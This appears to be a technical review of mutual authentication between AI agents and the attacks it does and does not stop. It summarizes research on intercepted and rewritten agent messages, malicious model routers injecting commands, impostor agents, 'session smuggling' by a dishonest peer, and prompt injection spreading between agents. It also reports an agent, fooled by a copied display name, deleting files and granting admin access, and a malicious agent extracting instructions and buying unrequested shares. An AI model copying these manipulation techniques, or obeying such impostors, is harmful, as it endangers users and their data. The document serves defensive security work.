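A2A fully meets all four conditions only when the planner does not check certificates, which usually means that someone has changed the default settings. An agent without a login needs a separate assessment, because its callers present nothing that an attacker could relay. An attacker can send it tasks directly, since it accepts them from anyone.

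The dishonest booking agent in the delegation chain does not fit the second condition. The planner chose it, checked its certificate and sent it the task, so it is not an outsider and has not taken anyone's place. The four conditions describe how an attacker gets between two parties who want to communicate directly. In a delegation chain, the two ends have agreed to communicate through an intermediary, so they also need evidence that it has passed on their requests faithfully.

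## What an agent does with a message from a false or dishonest peer

A false EAP server can capture a login or the victim's network traffic, but it can't make the laptop do much else because the laptop runs a fixed program that answers a challenge and joins a network. A false peer agent sends text, which the receiving agent's language model may treat as instructions.

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. A travel website that receives a ticket number stores it as a ticket number, whatever characters it contains. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and other agents' messages as one sequence of text, and has to work out from the wording which parts call for action. The agent then acts with its own tools and permissions, so a stranger posing as the planner can get it to order a flight without having any payment credentials.

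An agent that receives a task can also send instructions back to the agent that assigned it. In A2A, the planner assigns work and the booking agent reports back, but a reply such as "the airline needs the traveller's other bookings before it can confirm" is also a request, and the planner may comply with it.

The attacker can be in one of three positions:

| Attacker | In the booking example | Would proof of identity stop the attack? |
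|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the path | Someone between the planner and the booking agent rewrites the order | Yes, if the proof also protects the messages |
| Impostor | A stranger sends an order in the planner's name | Yes |
| Correctly authenticated agent that is dishonest or compromised | The travel company's real agent asks for data it does not need | No |

Of the three kinds of sender, only the outsider and the impostor exploit a failure of authentication. Researchers have tested all three, often under the single label "trust between agents".

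### Messages altered on the way

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested what an outside attacker could achieve by intercepting and changing the messages sent to a single agent. The attacker could not alter the agents and did not know which models they used. For each intercepted message, the attacker used a separate language model to analyze the message, evaluate how well the last attempt had worked, and write a new instruction for the targeted agent.

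By default, all the agents and the attacker ran on GPT-4o. The team built groups of agents with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and had them answer biology and physics questions or write short programs. Depending on the run, the attacker tried to make the group refuse every request, move each multiple-choice answer four letters along, or add a function that scans the names of files on the user's machine. Across 64 combinations of framework, task, goal and arrangement of agents, the share of tasks in which the final output met the attacker's goal ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%.

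Adding a function to a program usually worked better than changing a test answer. The program still worked with the extra function, whereas an answer of F stands out in a test whose options end at D. Success also depended on whose messages the attacker intercepted. In an AutoGen group where every agent could talk to every other, the attacker changed 43.9% of biology answers by intercepting messages to the second speaker, and 95.3% by intercepting messages to the third, who spoke last.

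He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems that imitate software companies. Against MetaGPT, which passes work down a chain, the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of tasks. Against ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and chief product officer, but succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of tasks through those playing the chief technology officer and programmer. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, which probably left the first two agents little room to pass on a strange request.

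The team assumed the interception rather than carrying it out on a network. If two remote agents exchange messages over properly verified TLS, this outsider cannot read or change them. The success rates therefore measure the harm once authentication has failed, not how often it fails.

Newer models don't seem to remove the problem. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description and ran it on Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemma 4 and no defence, it succeeded on every programming task in AutoGen, however the agents were connected. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in MetaGPT, it succeeded on 90% of tasks in one programming test and 100% in another. In Camel, its success rate on science questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% depending on how the agents were arranged, with no simple pattern, so the earlier finding that chains are the weakest arrangement may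 not hold generally. Lun and colleagues simulated the interception, and they treat their absolute rates as indicative only because the rates depend on the reconstruction.

### Intermediaries that the user has chosen

TLS does not protect messages from an attacker who runs a service that is supposed to decrypt them. Lun and colleagues give gateways and message brokers between agents as examples. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns a related service, the router that many agents use to reach their language model. A router offers models from several providers through one address and one account, so a developer can switch models without changing the agent.

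*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router between an agent and a model provider ends the agent's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider, so the router can read the whole conversation. The agent can check the router's certificate, but it can't tell whether a response is the model's own or a substitute.

A dishonest router is therefore a correctly authenticated party on its own connection, and a man-in-the-middle between the agent and the provider. What the agent lacks is proof of who wrote the response. (EAP-TLS also runs through an intermediary, the access point, but the handshake continues to the login server, so the access point cannot alter it unnoticed. This comparison is drawn here from the EAP standards.)

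Fu, Li and colleagues measured what four coding agents do with altered model responses in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). They ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on real software tasks through a router they controlled. They wrote 400 malicious changes and delivered them in four increasingly subtle ways. The crudest replaced the model's response with a malicious command, while the subtlest regenerated the response so that the command and the surrounding explanation matched.

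Without added safeguards, the agents blocked none of the four kinds of change. Two safeguards, a list of permitted actions and a review by another language model, helped but did not solve the problem. Both inspect the response that arrives but cannot establish that the provider's model produced it. Fu and colleagues assumed an honest provider and a router already in position, so the experiment does not measure how many routers misbehave.

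### Impostors

If a system never checks who is answering, an impostor can answer without intercepting anything. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, finds that agent systems often rely on conversational context and role descriptions to establish identity. An attacker can imitate both in text.

In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a system of ten agents, including a planner, two researchers, a programmer and several reviewers. The system identified each agent only by its place in the workflow. When it retried a failed step, it accepted whatever program answered at that place. The team substituted its own agents and counted a success when later agents accepted the false output and passed it on. The success rate was 0.76 to 0.78 with GPT-5-mini,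 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

Success rates were similar across three developers' models, which supports the team's view that the weakness lies in the system's design. Even a better model probably could not reliably detect an impostor that writes in the expected format, since the text may contain no sign of the deception. The reviewing agents filtered out some of the false material before it affected the answer, so the harm was smaller than one would expect from the success rate.

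Bappy and colleagues also examined 147 recorded runs of agents on two standard benchmarks. In 77 of them, they found the pattern that makes substitution possible, such as an agent repeating a failed call without checking that the same program replied. The runs involved no attacker, so they show only that the opportunity for substitution exists.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which the impostor was a person. On the chat service Discord, someone asked an agent they did not own for privileged actions, and the agent refused. The person then changed their display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation in which it had flagged them as suspicious. The agent accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access. It sensibly reserved privileged actions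 for its owner, but it identified the owner by a name that anyone could type. This single case does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

In A2A, an impostor could enter earlier, when an agent searches for another agent to do a job. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, describes a hypothetical attacker who forges the reply to such a search to introduce a malicious agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report that the A2ASecBench benchmark includes tests of both forged Agent Cards and agents that misrepresent their abilities. LevelBlue, a security company, considered an agent that lies on its own card without impersonating another agent. The agent that assigns work uses a language model to choose among the cards, so a dishonest agent can exaggerate its skills to win tasks.

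### Real agents that are dishonest

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated "agent session smuggling", a technique that a malicious A2A agent can use once it is correctly connected. A financial assistant sent a malicious research assistant an ordinary request for market news. Before returning the expected summary, the research assistant used the open conversation to make requests of its own.

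In one demonstration, a series of apparently harmless questions led the financial assistant to reveal its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, the research assistant persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. A typical chat window would show the user only the final summary. The second demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had.

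Authentication did not fail in this attack, because nobody intercepted a message or posed as another agent. Palo Alto Networks states that the technique does not reveal a vulnerability in A2A. Signed Agent Cards would keep out impostors, but they would not prevent a trusted agent from turning malicious. The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how reliably it works, because the company gives no success rates.

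*Under the Influence* (2026) tested six leading models in three simulated environments and found that a malicious adviser could influence all six. When asked, the models could assess the adviser's intentions accurately, so the researchers attribute the failures to naive trust. Prompting the models to consider the adviser's intentions before acting helped, although the benefit varied between models.

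### Real agents that someone else has misled

An agent can also pass on an attack without any dishonest intent on its owner's part. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, report that all 18 models they tested ran malicious software at another agent's request, including models that had refused a user or a document. The team delivered the same kind of malicious request in three ways:

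| How the request arrived | Models that ran the software at least once |
|---|---|
| In the user's own message | 17 of 18 |
| As hidden text in a document that the agent looked up | 15 of 18 |
| From another agent, which had read such a document | 18 of 18 |

The agent that passed on the request was genuine, and the message arrived unaltered. The attacker had tampered only with a document, so authenticating the agent would have made no difference.

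The result is weaker evidence than it first appears that models trust other agents more than other sources. A model counted as vulnerable if at least one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Only three models had refused in either of the other settings, so the contrast between agents and other sources depends on those three. The second agent also received the command without the insistent wording that surrounded it in the document. This may have given it less reason to be suspicious, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from trust in a peer.

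Whether the attack succeeded also depended on the tool. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated the test on three of the models with a tool that could only check a network connection. The attack through another agent failed on all three, because the second agent extracted the network address and ignored the rest. It succeeded on all three when the tool was a file-search program that could also start other programs.

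Models have improved since then, at least against direct orders. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6. They planted forged records among genuine ones in a collection of files, then asked questions about 180 fictional facts. In each product, a strong model either searched the files itself or acted as planner and relied on a weaker model to search them. An explicit instruction hidden in the files failed wherever they tried it, but forged records without any instruction sometimes worked:

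| Product and forgery | Strong model searches alone | Weaker model searches for it | Equally strong model searches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note by a senior archivist | 1 of 180 wrong | 20 of 180 wrong | 0 of 180 wrong |
| Claude Code, several forged documents together | 1 of 180 wrong | 75 of 180 wrong | 0 of 180 wrong |
| Codex, false note by a senior archivist | 0 of 180 wrong | 44 of 180 wrong | 1 of 180 wrong |

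Delegation was harmless when both models were equally strong, so the weaker reader seems to be the main cause. Each forgery in the table had two signs that it was false, including a missing reference line. When several forgeries appeared together in Claude Code, the strong model noticed the missing line every time it read the files itself, but the weaker model mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 reports. Even when a report mentioned it, the strong model sometimes accepted the false claim.

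The table shows the forgeries that best fit this explanation. Other forgeries fooled the strong model directly. Codex accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases without any delegation. The attack did not carry over to a codebase, where checking a claim took one quick search. Wang and Mannby forced the products to delegate in these tests, so the rates don't show how often users would encounter the problem in ordinary work.

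This experiment, like the one by Lupinacci and colleagues, involved genuine agents and a poisoned source. The planner could identify the agent that had sent the report.

### Is prompt injection the real problem?

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads so that the model follows them instead of its real task. A critic could argue that this is the main danger and authentication is a side issue. An attacker who can take control of a genuine agent with a planted document has little reason to intercept a connection or impersonate anyone. And if a model could reliably ignore malicious instructions, it might not matter who sent them.

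Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which malicious instructions spread from one agent to the next. In one study, a single doctored image spread through more than a million agents. The attackers needed no access to the channels between agents, because each affected agent passed the instructions on in its normal messages. Mutual authentication on every channel would have confirmed the identity of each agent that passed them on.

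Bappy and colleagues rank prompt injection as the most effective of the four attacks they tested, which seems to support the critic too. However, they report a lower success rate for prompt injection (0.61 to 0.72) than for impostors, even though prompt injection reduced the accuracy of the final answers the most. The team also defined success differently for each attack, so the success rates aren't a fair comparison of the two problems.

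The second part of the argument is weaker, because an impostor's message need not contain anything suspicious. The booking agent is meant to carry out orders like "Book a seat from Lisbon to Oslo and charge the employer", and if a stranger sends that order, the only thing wrong with it is who sent it. A model that resisted every hidden instruction would still have to obey the planner, so it would also obey anyone it mistook for the planner.

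To defend itself with a rule such as "accept orders only from the employer's planner", an agent needs proof of who sent each order. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* refused a stranger's requests, but its rule failed as soon as the stranger used the owner's name. With better judgement, the agent might have been more cautious, but it still would not have known who was typing.

Defences against prompt injection can depend on authentication. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) proposes a defence that assumes the user is trustworthy and retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering. It explicitly excludes man-in-the-middle attacks. This is a reasonable way to study one problem at a time, but something else must then prevent the tampering. The router experiment by Fu and colleagues shows that, without such protection, a router can replace a harmless response even if the provider's model resisted every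 injected instruction.

Even with proof of who sent a message, the agent must still apply the rule for handling it. A model may not do so consistently if the rule is only written in its instructions, and ordinary software outside the model can enforce it more reliably. When agents pass work along a chain, the proof must also extend back to whoever started the task.

Some useful rules don't depend on the sender. An agent with no payment tool cannot make a payment, whoever asks. Palo Alto Networks recommends that a person approve sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. This would help against both impostors and dishonest partners, if the person notices that something is wrong. Such limits reduce the damage, but they don't help the agent tell a genuine order from an identical false one.

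Forged information needs another kind of check. In the tests by Wang and Mannby, the harmful message often contained a false fact rather than an instruction, and it came from the right agent. Giving the planner access to the original record worked much better than telling it who had summarised the record. In a separate simulation, five strong models repeated a misled agent's error in 751 of 757 cases when they saw only its report, and made no errors in 780 cases when they also saw the source.

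### Attacks outside the laboratory

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) documents real attacks by intermediaries. The researchers tested 28 paid routers, bought through online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into responses. Another 17 routers used or tested cloud credentials planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to the researchers.

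Some of the malicious routers tried to avoid detection. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one began changing commands only after 50 requests, and another targeted sessions in which the agent could act without a person's approval. A short test could miss both. The sample came largely from cheap or free services, so the share of malicious routers is weak evidence about the large commercial ones. The study did not count how many users were harmed.

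The router operator took real money, but from a wallet that the researchers had left as bait. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes this as real cryptocurrency theft.

In a separate incident in March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. Fu and colleagues report that the altered versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Help Net Security notes that the code could also access every request and response that an affected router handled. Developers had chosen LiteLLM themselves, so the attack compromised an intermediary they trusted, and checking the router's certificate would not have revealed it.

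These incidents concern the connection between an agent and its model. The evidence for attacks by a false or dishonest peer agent comes from tests. Palo Alto Networks had not seen session smuggling in real use when it published its demonstrations, and the experiments on intercepted messages, substituted agents and poisoned documents all ran on systems the researchers controlled.

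## Methods that authenticate both sides, and what each leaves open

Mutual TLS is the most established way for two programs to authenticate each other in a single exchange. Each side needs a certificate, which is a burden when agents start and stop within minutes. SPIFFE, an open framework for naming programs and issuing their credentials, automates this work. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that run SPIFFE in production.

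### How an agent gets a certificate

Suppose the employer runs its planner in a data centre with SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE:

1. The planner starts and asks SPIRE for a credential. It doesn't need a password, so nobody has to store one for it.
2. SPIRE looks up how the planner is running, for instance on which machine and under which account, and compares this with rules that the employer has set.
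3. If they match, SPIRE issues a certificate that links a public key to a name such as spiffe://employer.example/planner. The planner holds the matching private key.
4. The certificate soon expires, and SPIRE replaces it automatically if the planner is still running.

The first part of the name, employer.example, is the trust domain, which covers all the programs under one issuer. A thief who copies the private key can use it only until the certificate expires. (Not everything that SPIFFE issues works this way. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, point out that one of its formats is a short-lived bearer token, so an agent that "uses SPIFFE" does not necessarily use mTLS.)

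### The handshake and the session keys

When the planner connects to the booking agent over mTLS, the two sides create their keys and prove their identities together:

1. Each side picks a fresh secret number and sends a public value computed from it. By combining its own secret with the other's public value, each side gets the same shared secret *Z*, which an eavesdropper can't compute.
2. The booking agent sends its certificate and signs a hash of all the handshake messages so far, including both public values.
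3. The planner checks the certificate and the signature. It then sends its own certificate and signs a hash of the messages up to that point, which now include the booking agent's certificate.
4. The booking agent checks the planner's certificate and signature.

Both sides derive the session keys as

*k* = KDF(*Z*, H(*m*))

where KDF is a function that turns a secret into keys, H is a hash function and *m* is the handshake up to the end of the booking agent's part.

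An attacker who forwards these messages unchanged doesn't learn *Z*, so they can't read or alter the later traffic. If they replace the public values with their own, the two sides sign different handshakes and the checks fail. mTLS therefore stops the live relay that defeats EAP-MD5.

In a 2026 draft, AI agents join campus networks through EAP-TLS, which uses a TLS handshake. If the network requires a certificate from the agent as well as presenting its own, both sides authenticate, and the agent does not repeat the EAP-MD5 flaw when it joins. This login covers only the network, so it does not authenticate the agent to a payment tool that the agent calls afterwards.

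### What each side has to check

A valid certificate is not enough, because it may belong to a genuine program other than the intended one. *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (Salowey and Rosomakho, 2026) sets out the necessary checks. It is a draft from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group on identity for running programs, or "workloads".

Each side keeps a list of the issuer it trusts for each trust domain. The booking agent must reject a certificate for employer.example unless it traces back to the issuer listed for that domain. Otherwise, any issuer on the list could certify a false planner. The booking agent must also check the whole name, including the trust domain, because a stranger can easily set up a program called "planner" in another domain.

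The planner also has to know which identity to expect. If it accepted any certificate from the travel company's issuer, the company's seat-map program could pose as its booking agent. Hartman and colleagues describe a compromised print server that exploited a similar gap. If the planner connects to a web address such as booking.example, the certificate must also contain that address. If it doesn't, the planner must end the connection, even if the SPIFFE name is correct.

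On its side, the booking agent must require the planner's certificate during the handshake, and then decide whether this planner may order flights.

### How a gateway breaks the proof

Many companies put a gateway in front of their programs to inspect requests or spread them across several machines. The gateway ends the caller's TLS connection and opens a new one. If the payment company has such a gateway, the booking agent authenticates the gateway, and the gateway authenticates itself to the payment tool. Even if both connections use mTLS correctly, the booking agent and the payment tool have not authenticated each other.

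The gateway could write the booking agent's name in a header of the forwarded request. The payment tool would then rely on the gateway to report the name correctly. Salowey and Rosomakho don't allow an unprotected header to override the identity in the certificate, and recommend adding proof to the messages themselves when identity has to pass through a gateway.

A company often accepts this risk because it runs the gateway and trusts it. But an attacker who takes over the gateway is in the same position as the dishonest model routers.

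### Tokens that need a private key

Sender-constrained tokens are a smaller step up from bearer tokens, and OAuth has two standard kinds.

The login server puts a hash of the agent's certificate in a certificate-bound token. The payment tool checks that this hash matches the certificate the agent used in the mTLS handshake. A thief who copies the token can't complete a handshake with that certificate without the agent's private key. But if the agent's mTLS connection ends at a gateway, the payment tool receives only the gateway's certificate, so the gateway has to do the check or pass on the agent's certificate.

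DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, works over ordinary TLS. The token contains a hash of the agent's public key. With each request, the agent signs a short statement containing the type of request, the web address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token. The payment tool checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the hash in the token. The statement can pass through a gateway, but it does not cover the body of the request, so a dishonest gateway could change the amount of a charge.

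Both kinds are evidence about the caller only. The agent still relies on the TLS certificate to identify the tool.

### Proof inside the message

The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines a certificate for use in TLS and an identity token for use inside messages. Like a certificate, the identity token links a program's name to its public key. A program must never use the token as a bearer token, so each request also needs a signature made with the matching private key. WIMSE is developing two ways to provide that signature.

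The simpler one is the proof token, which resembles DPoP. Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, describe a small signed statement that lasts for minutes or seconds. Without its formatting, it is

*p* = Sign(*k*, *a*, *t*, *j*, H(*W*))

where *k* is the caller's private key, *a* the intended recipient, *t* the expiry time, *j* a unique identifier and *W* the identity token. Because *a* is part of the signature, a seat-map tool that receives the statement can't use it at the payment tool. An EAP-MD5 response lacks exactly this. But the proof token leaves most of the request and all of the response unprotected, and Campbell and Schwenkschuster state that it gives no protection from an actively malicious intermediary.

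The March version of their draft let a caller send a bearer token in the same request while a company moved from one system to the other. The August version rules this out, because a server that accepts either credential is only as secure as the weaker one. The change has a side effect for agents. The proof token now occupies the header field in which MCP clients send their access tokens, so an agent could not use both in one request as the specifications stand. (This follows from comparing the two specifications.)

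HTTP message signatures protect more. Under the profile in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026), the caller signs the type of request, the path, the identity token, a hash of the body, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a random number. A gateway that changed the amount of a charge would invalidate the signature. The signature leaves out the host name because gateways often rewrite it. Instead, the payment tool checks the intended recipient against a list in its own settings. It must not take the expected value from the request, which an attacker could have written.

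A gateway can still change headers that the signature does not cover, or capture a request and send it again. The random number lets the payment tool recognise a repeated request, but Salowey and Sheffer recommend this check rather than require it. The check is difficult when several machines share the work, since each would need to know which numbers the others have seen.

### When the response has no signature

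The profile requires the caller to sign requests, but only recommends that the server sign responses. On a direct TLS connection this matters little, since the server's certificate already shows where the response came from. When TLS ends at a gateway, the certificate identifies only the gateway, so without a signed response the booking agent has no proof that the payment tool wrote the confirmation or even received the charge. A compromised gateway could discard the request and reply that the payment had gone through.

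Between the two ends, authentication then runs only from the caller to the server, as in EAP-MD5. The WIMSE drafts do not make this comparison, and it is imperfect. The signed request names its recipient and covers the message, so the gateway can't redirect or alter it, whereas an attacker can relay an EAP-MD5 response. In both cases, though, a rogue server can give an answer that the client can't verify.

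According to the IETF's notes from the July 2026 WIMSE meeting, a participant asked whether an attacker could strip the signature from a response. Yaron Sheffer replied that this was up to each deployment. A later version of the draft lets the caller demand a signed response. The server must then sign or return an error, and the caller must reject anything unsigned. The signed response repeats the request's random number *n*, so a gateway can't answer one request with an old response to another.

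A caller that doesn't require a signed response must accept an unsigned one, even from a server that normally signs. This is another downgrade risk, which the caller can remove with one setting. However, a server may be unable to sign a streamed response, and both MCP and A2A allow streaming. An agent that always requires a signature may therefore get errors instead of partial results.

### The IETF's draft for agents

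Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, argue that agents need no new authentication protocol. They treat an agent as a workload that repeatedly queries a language model and calls tools until it finishes. Like any other workload, it needs a name, a credential linked to a private key, and a way to get limited permissions. SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth already supply most of this.

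The draft calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, it doesn't identify the caller, and companies tend to keep it for a long time because replacing it is awkward. Many of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues counted relied on such keys. The draft also bars the language model from seeing any credentials, so a prompt injection can't make it reveal them. An ordinary program around the model has to add them to each request.

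Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that proof carried inside messages still works through a gateway because it is independent of the connection, but that for the same reason an attacker may be able to relay or replay it. They list the usual precautions of short lifetimes, named recipients, unique identifiers and signatures tied to a particular request. These reduce the opportunity for an attack but don't provide the cryptographic binding that mTLS gives on a direct connection.

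The July draft says much more about agents proving their identity to tools than about the reverse. It defines agent authentication as how an agent authenticates itself to models and tools, and it covers tools proving their identity to agents only in the passages on mTLS and optional response signing. But it also adopts the security rules of the standards it builds on, and both of WIMSE's message-level methods require the caller to check the server's name over TLS. An agent that follows all of these rules will therefore identify whatever terminates its TLS connection. The draft doesn't settle how the agent should identify a tool behind a gateway.

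At the July meeting, most speakers supported the draft. One objected that it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload, citing an agent that has only a client ID and a secret. The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September had replaced the July version with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, named after the "Agent Identity Management System" it describes. It is still a working document, not a standard.

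### Carrying identity across several agents

None of these methods tells the airline's agent that the employee asked for the flight. For that, identity has to travel with the task.

OAuth Token Exchange is the most conventional option. The booking agent sends the token it received to a login server, which issues a new one for use with the airline's agent. The new token can name both the employee and the booking agent acting for them. If the airline uses a different login server, the booking agent gets a signed grant from its own login server and exchanges it for a token at the airline's. This works only if the airline's server trusts the one that signed the grant.

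Kasselman and colleagues suggest using transaction tokens inside one company. The payment tool could exchange the booking agent's token for one that fixes the details of a single charge. A thief who found this new token in a log could not use it to charge a different amount.

The token exchange standard lets a token list earlier parties but doesn't require it, so Prakash's objection that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain is too strong. The objection that only a login server can narrow a token's permissions is more persuasive. The booking agent has to contact one every time it wants to pass on less authority than it has.

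Prakash's own proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), avoids this with a token that grows along the chain. In the booking example:

1. The employee's side signs the first block. It might allow a flight booking, set a spending limit and an expiry time, and permit at most three further agents.
2. The planner adds a block that names the booking agent, states the purpose and can reduce the permissions. It signs the block with its own key.
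3. The booking agent does the same for the airline's agent.
4. The airline's agent can add a final block with a hash of the result and the cost.

Anyone with the public keys can check the whole chain without contacting a login server. If an agent tries to give itself wider permissions than the previous block allows, the check fails.

Prakash implemented AIP in Python and Rust and measured its overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and checking a chain of five delegations takes less than a millisecond. In a test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The small share is expected because language models take much longer to run than signature checks, but it weakens the argument that verifying every step would slow agents down too much.

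AIP also rejected all 600 attempted attacks in six categories. This is good evidence that the software enforces its own rules, but weaker evidence of security in general, because the protocol's designer also chose the attacks. AIP agents publish a file containing their public keys, signed with one of those keys. Prakash states that the signature reveals tampering even if an attacker controls the domain that hosts the file, but this seems wrong, because such an attacker could replace both the key and the signature. A reader who had never seen the old key would not notice the change, just as with a forged Agent Card that supplies its own key.

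Budzyn and colleagues propose putting each message in a signed envelope that stays intact from the first agent to the last. The envelopes use CBOR, a binary format that can represent the same data in exactly one way. Like the fixed form of a signed Agent Card, this keeps the signature valid after another program has read the message and encoded it again. If the planner signed its order this way, the booking agent could not alter the order before passing it on, though it could still write a false message of its own.

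Each agent can also attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a message obeys a policy without revealing its content. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a false or malicious message can pass this test if it has the permitted form. The proofs take a lot of computing power to produce, and the envelope grows with every agent that adds one. The paper presents an architecture but no working system or measurements, so it is hard to know whether the computing time and envelope size would be tolerable.

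Even inside one company, a chain can hide which agent made a request when a planner starts smaller agents and lets them use its credentials. The airline would then see every request as coming from the planner. A proposal called PEDIGREE, which the WIMSE group discussed in July, would record each step separately. One participant asked how agents could share a credential if using it requires a private key. The agents could share the key too, but Salowey and Rosomakho forbid unrelated programs from doing so.

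### The planner and the booking agent in four set-ups

The four set-ups below show the effect of these methods on a single connection. In the first, the planner sends a bearer token over TLS without checking the booking agent's certificate. In the second, it checks the certificate. The third adds a signed Agent Card and a DPoP token. In the fourth, the two agents use mTLS and sign both requests and responses.

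The table shows how far each set-up removes the four conditions derived from EAP-MD5. It assumes that there is no gateway between the agents and that both agents perform every check the set-up provides. The assessments follow from the specifications, and no published study has compared these four set-ups.

| Condition | Unverified connection | TLS and bearer token | TLS, signed card and DPoP token | mTLS and signed messages |
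|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party acts without proof of who is at the other end | Not removed | Removed for the planner only | Removed for the planner, and mostly for the booking agent | Removed |
| An outsider can get into the path or take the place of the real endpoint | Not removed | Partly removed. A false card can still give the wrong address | Mostly removed, if the planner has the card publisher's key from a reliable source | Mostly removed, if the planner knows which identity to expect |
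| Keys tied to the authentication do not protect the later traffic | Not removed | Removed for the booking agent's proof only | Removed for the booking agent's proof only | Removed |
| Others can relay or reuse what a party presents | Not removed | Partly removed, if the token names its recipient | Mostly removed. A captured proof works only briefly and at the same address | Removed |

The largest improvement comes from checking the certificate, which closes the gap most like the one in EAP-MD5.

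A better token can't replace that check. Suppose the planner uses DPoP but does not verify the connection, and an attacker poses as booking.example. The planner correctly signs a statement for booking.example, and the attacker passes it to the real booking agent with the token, as in the live relay. The attacker can even change the order, because the signed statement doesn't cover it.

mTLS behaves differently under the same mistake. The planner's signature covers the certificate that the attacker presented, so the real booking agent would reject it. The planner might still send the traveller's details to the impostor, but the impostor could not use the planner's identity to order a flight.

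By the EAP standard's definition, only the fourth set-up provides mutual authentication. The third gives each side good evidence of the other's identity, but through two separate checks, which may be enough for many bookings. Signed messages are most useful when a gateway sits between the two sides or when the companies later disagree about what was ordered. If the fourth set-up includes a gateway, the third condition applies again, because the gateway holds the keys to both connections and can read the traffic. The signatures still show who wrote each message, provided the planner requires signed responses.

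No set-up in the table deals with an authenticated agent that is dishonest, or tells the airline's agent who started the task.

### What mutual authentication costs

Some companies lack the systems to issue certificates. SPIRE needs its own servers to check machines, register programs and sign certificates. Prakash considers this too heavy for short-lived agents and certificates too slow to issue. Kasselman and colleagues disagree, and regard SPIFFE as a proven way to issue short-lived credentials automatically. Both views may be right for different users. A company that already runs SPIRE can add agents with little extra work, while a developer with two agents would have to set up the servers first.

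Short certificate lifetimes limit the harm from one program's stolen key, but not the harm from a stolen issuer key. Salowey and Rosomakho warn that anyone who steals the issuer's private key can impersonate programs for as long as others trust that issuer. Client certificates also reveal the caller's name to the server, which may log it, so a company may want to keep details of internal projects out of those names.

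Handshakes will probably get larger too. Future quantum computers could forge the signatures TLS uses today. Budzyn and colleagues note that ML-DSA, one of the replacements, produces signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common current type. Each certificate chain contains several signatures, and mTLS sends a chain in each direction. The extra delay comes from sending the data rather than checking it, so it would matter more for a drone on a weak radio link than for a planner in a data centre.

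Trust between organisations is harder to automate. Browsers and other web software come with a shared list of certification authorities, so the planner can check booking.example's certificate without any arrangement with the travel company. No such list exists for workload identities, so the employer and the travel company each have to learn which issuer is authoritative for the other's trust domain. Today they usually arrange this privately, which is a serious obstacle for a planner that finds a new travel agent in a registry and tries to book within seconds.

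At the July meeting, two WIMSE authors proposed that organisations publish this information in a standard file, as OAuth login servers already do. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from Anthropic, takes a similar approach for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The service receiving the requests decides once to trust the platform's issuer, using its published keys, and can then recognise each agent by an identifier that the platform never reassigns. In both cases a program can fetch the keys automatically, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust the organisation that published them.
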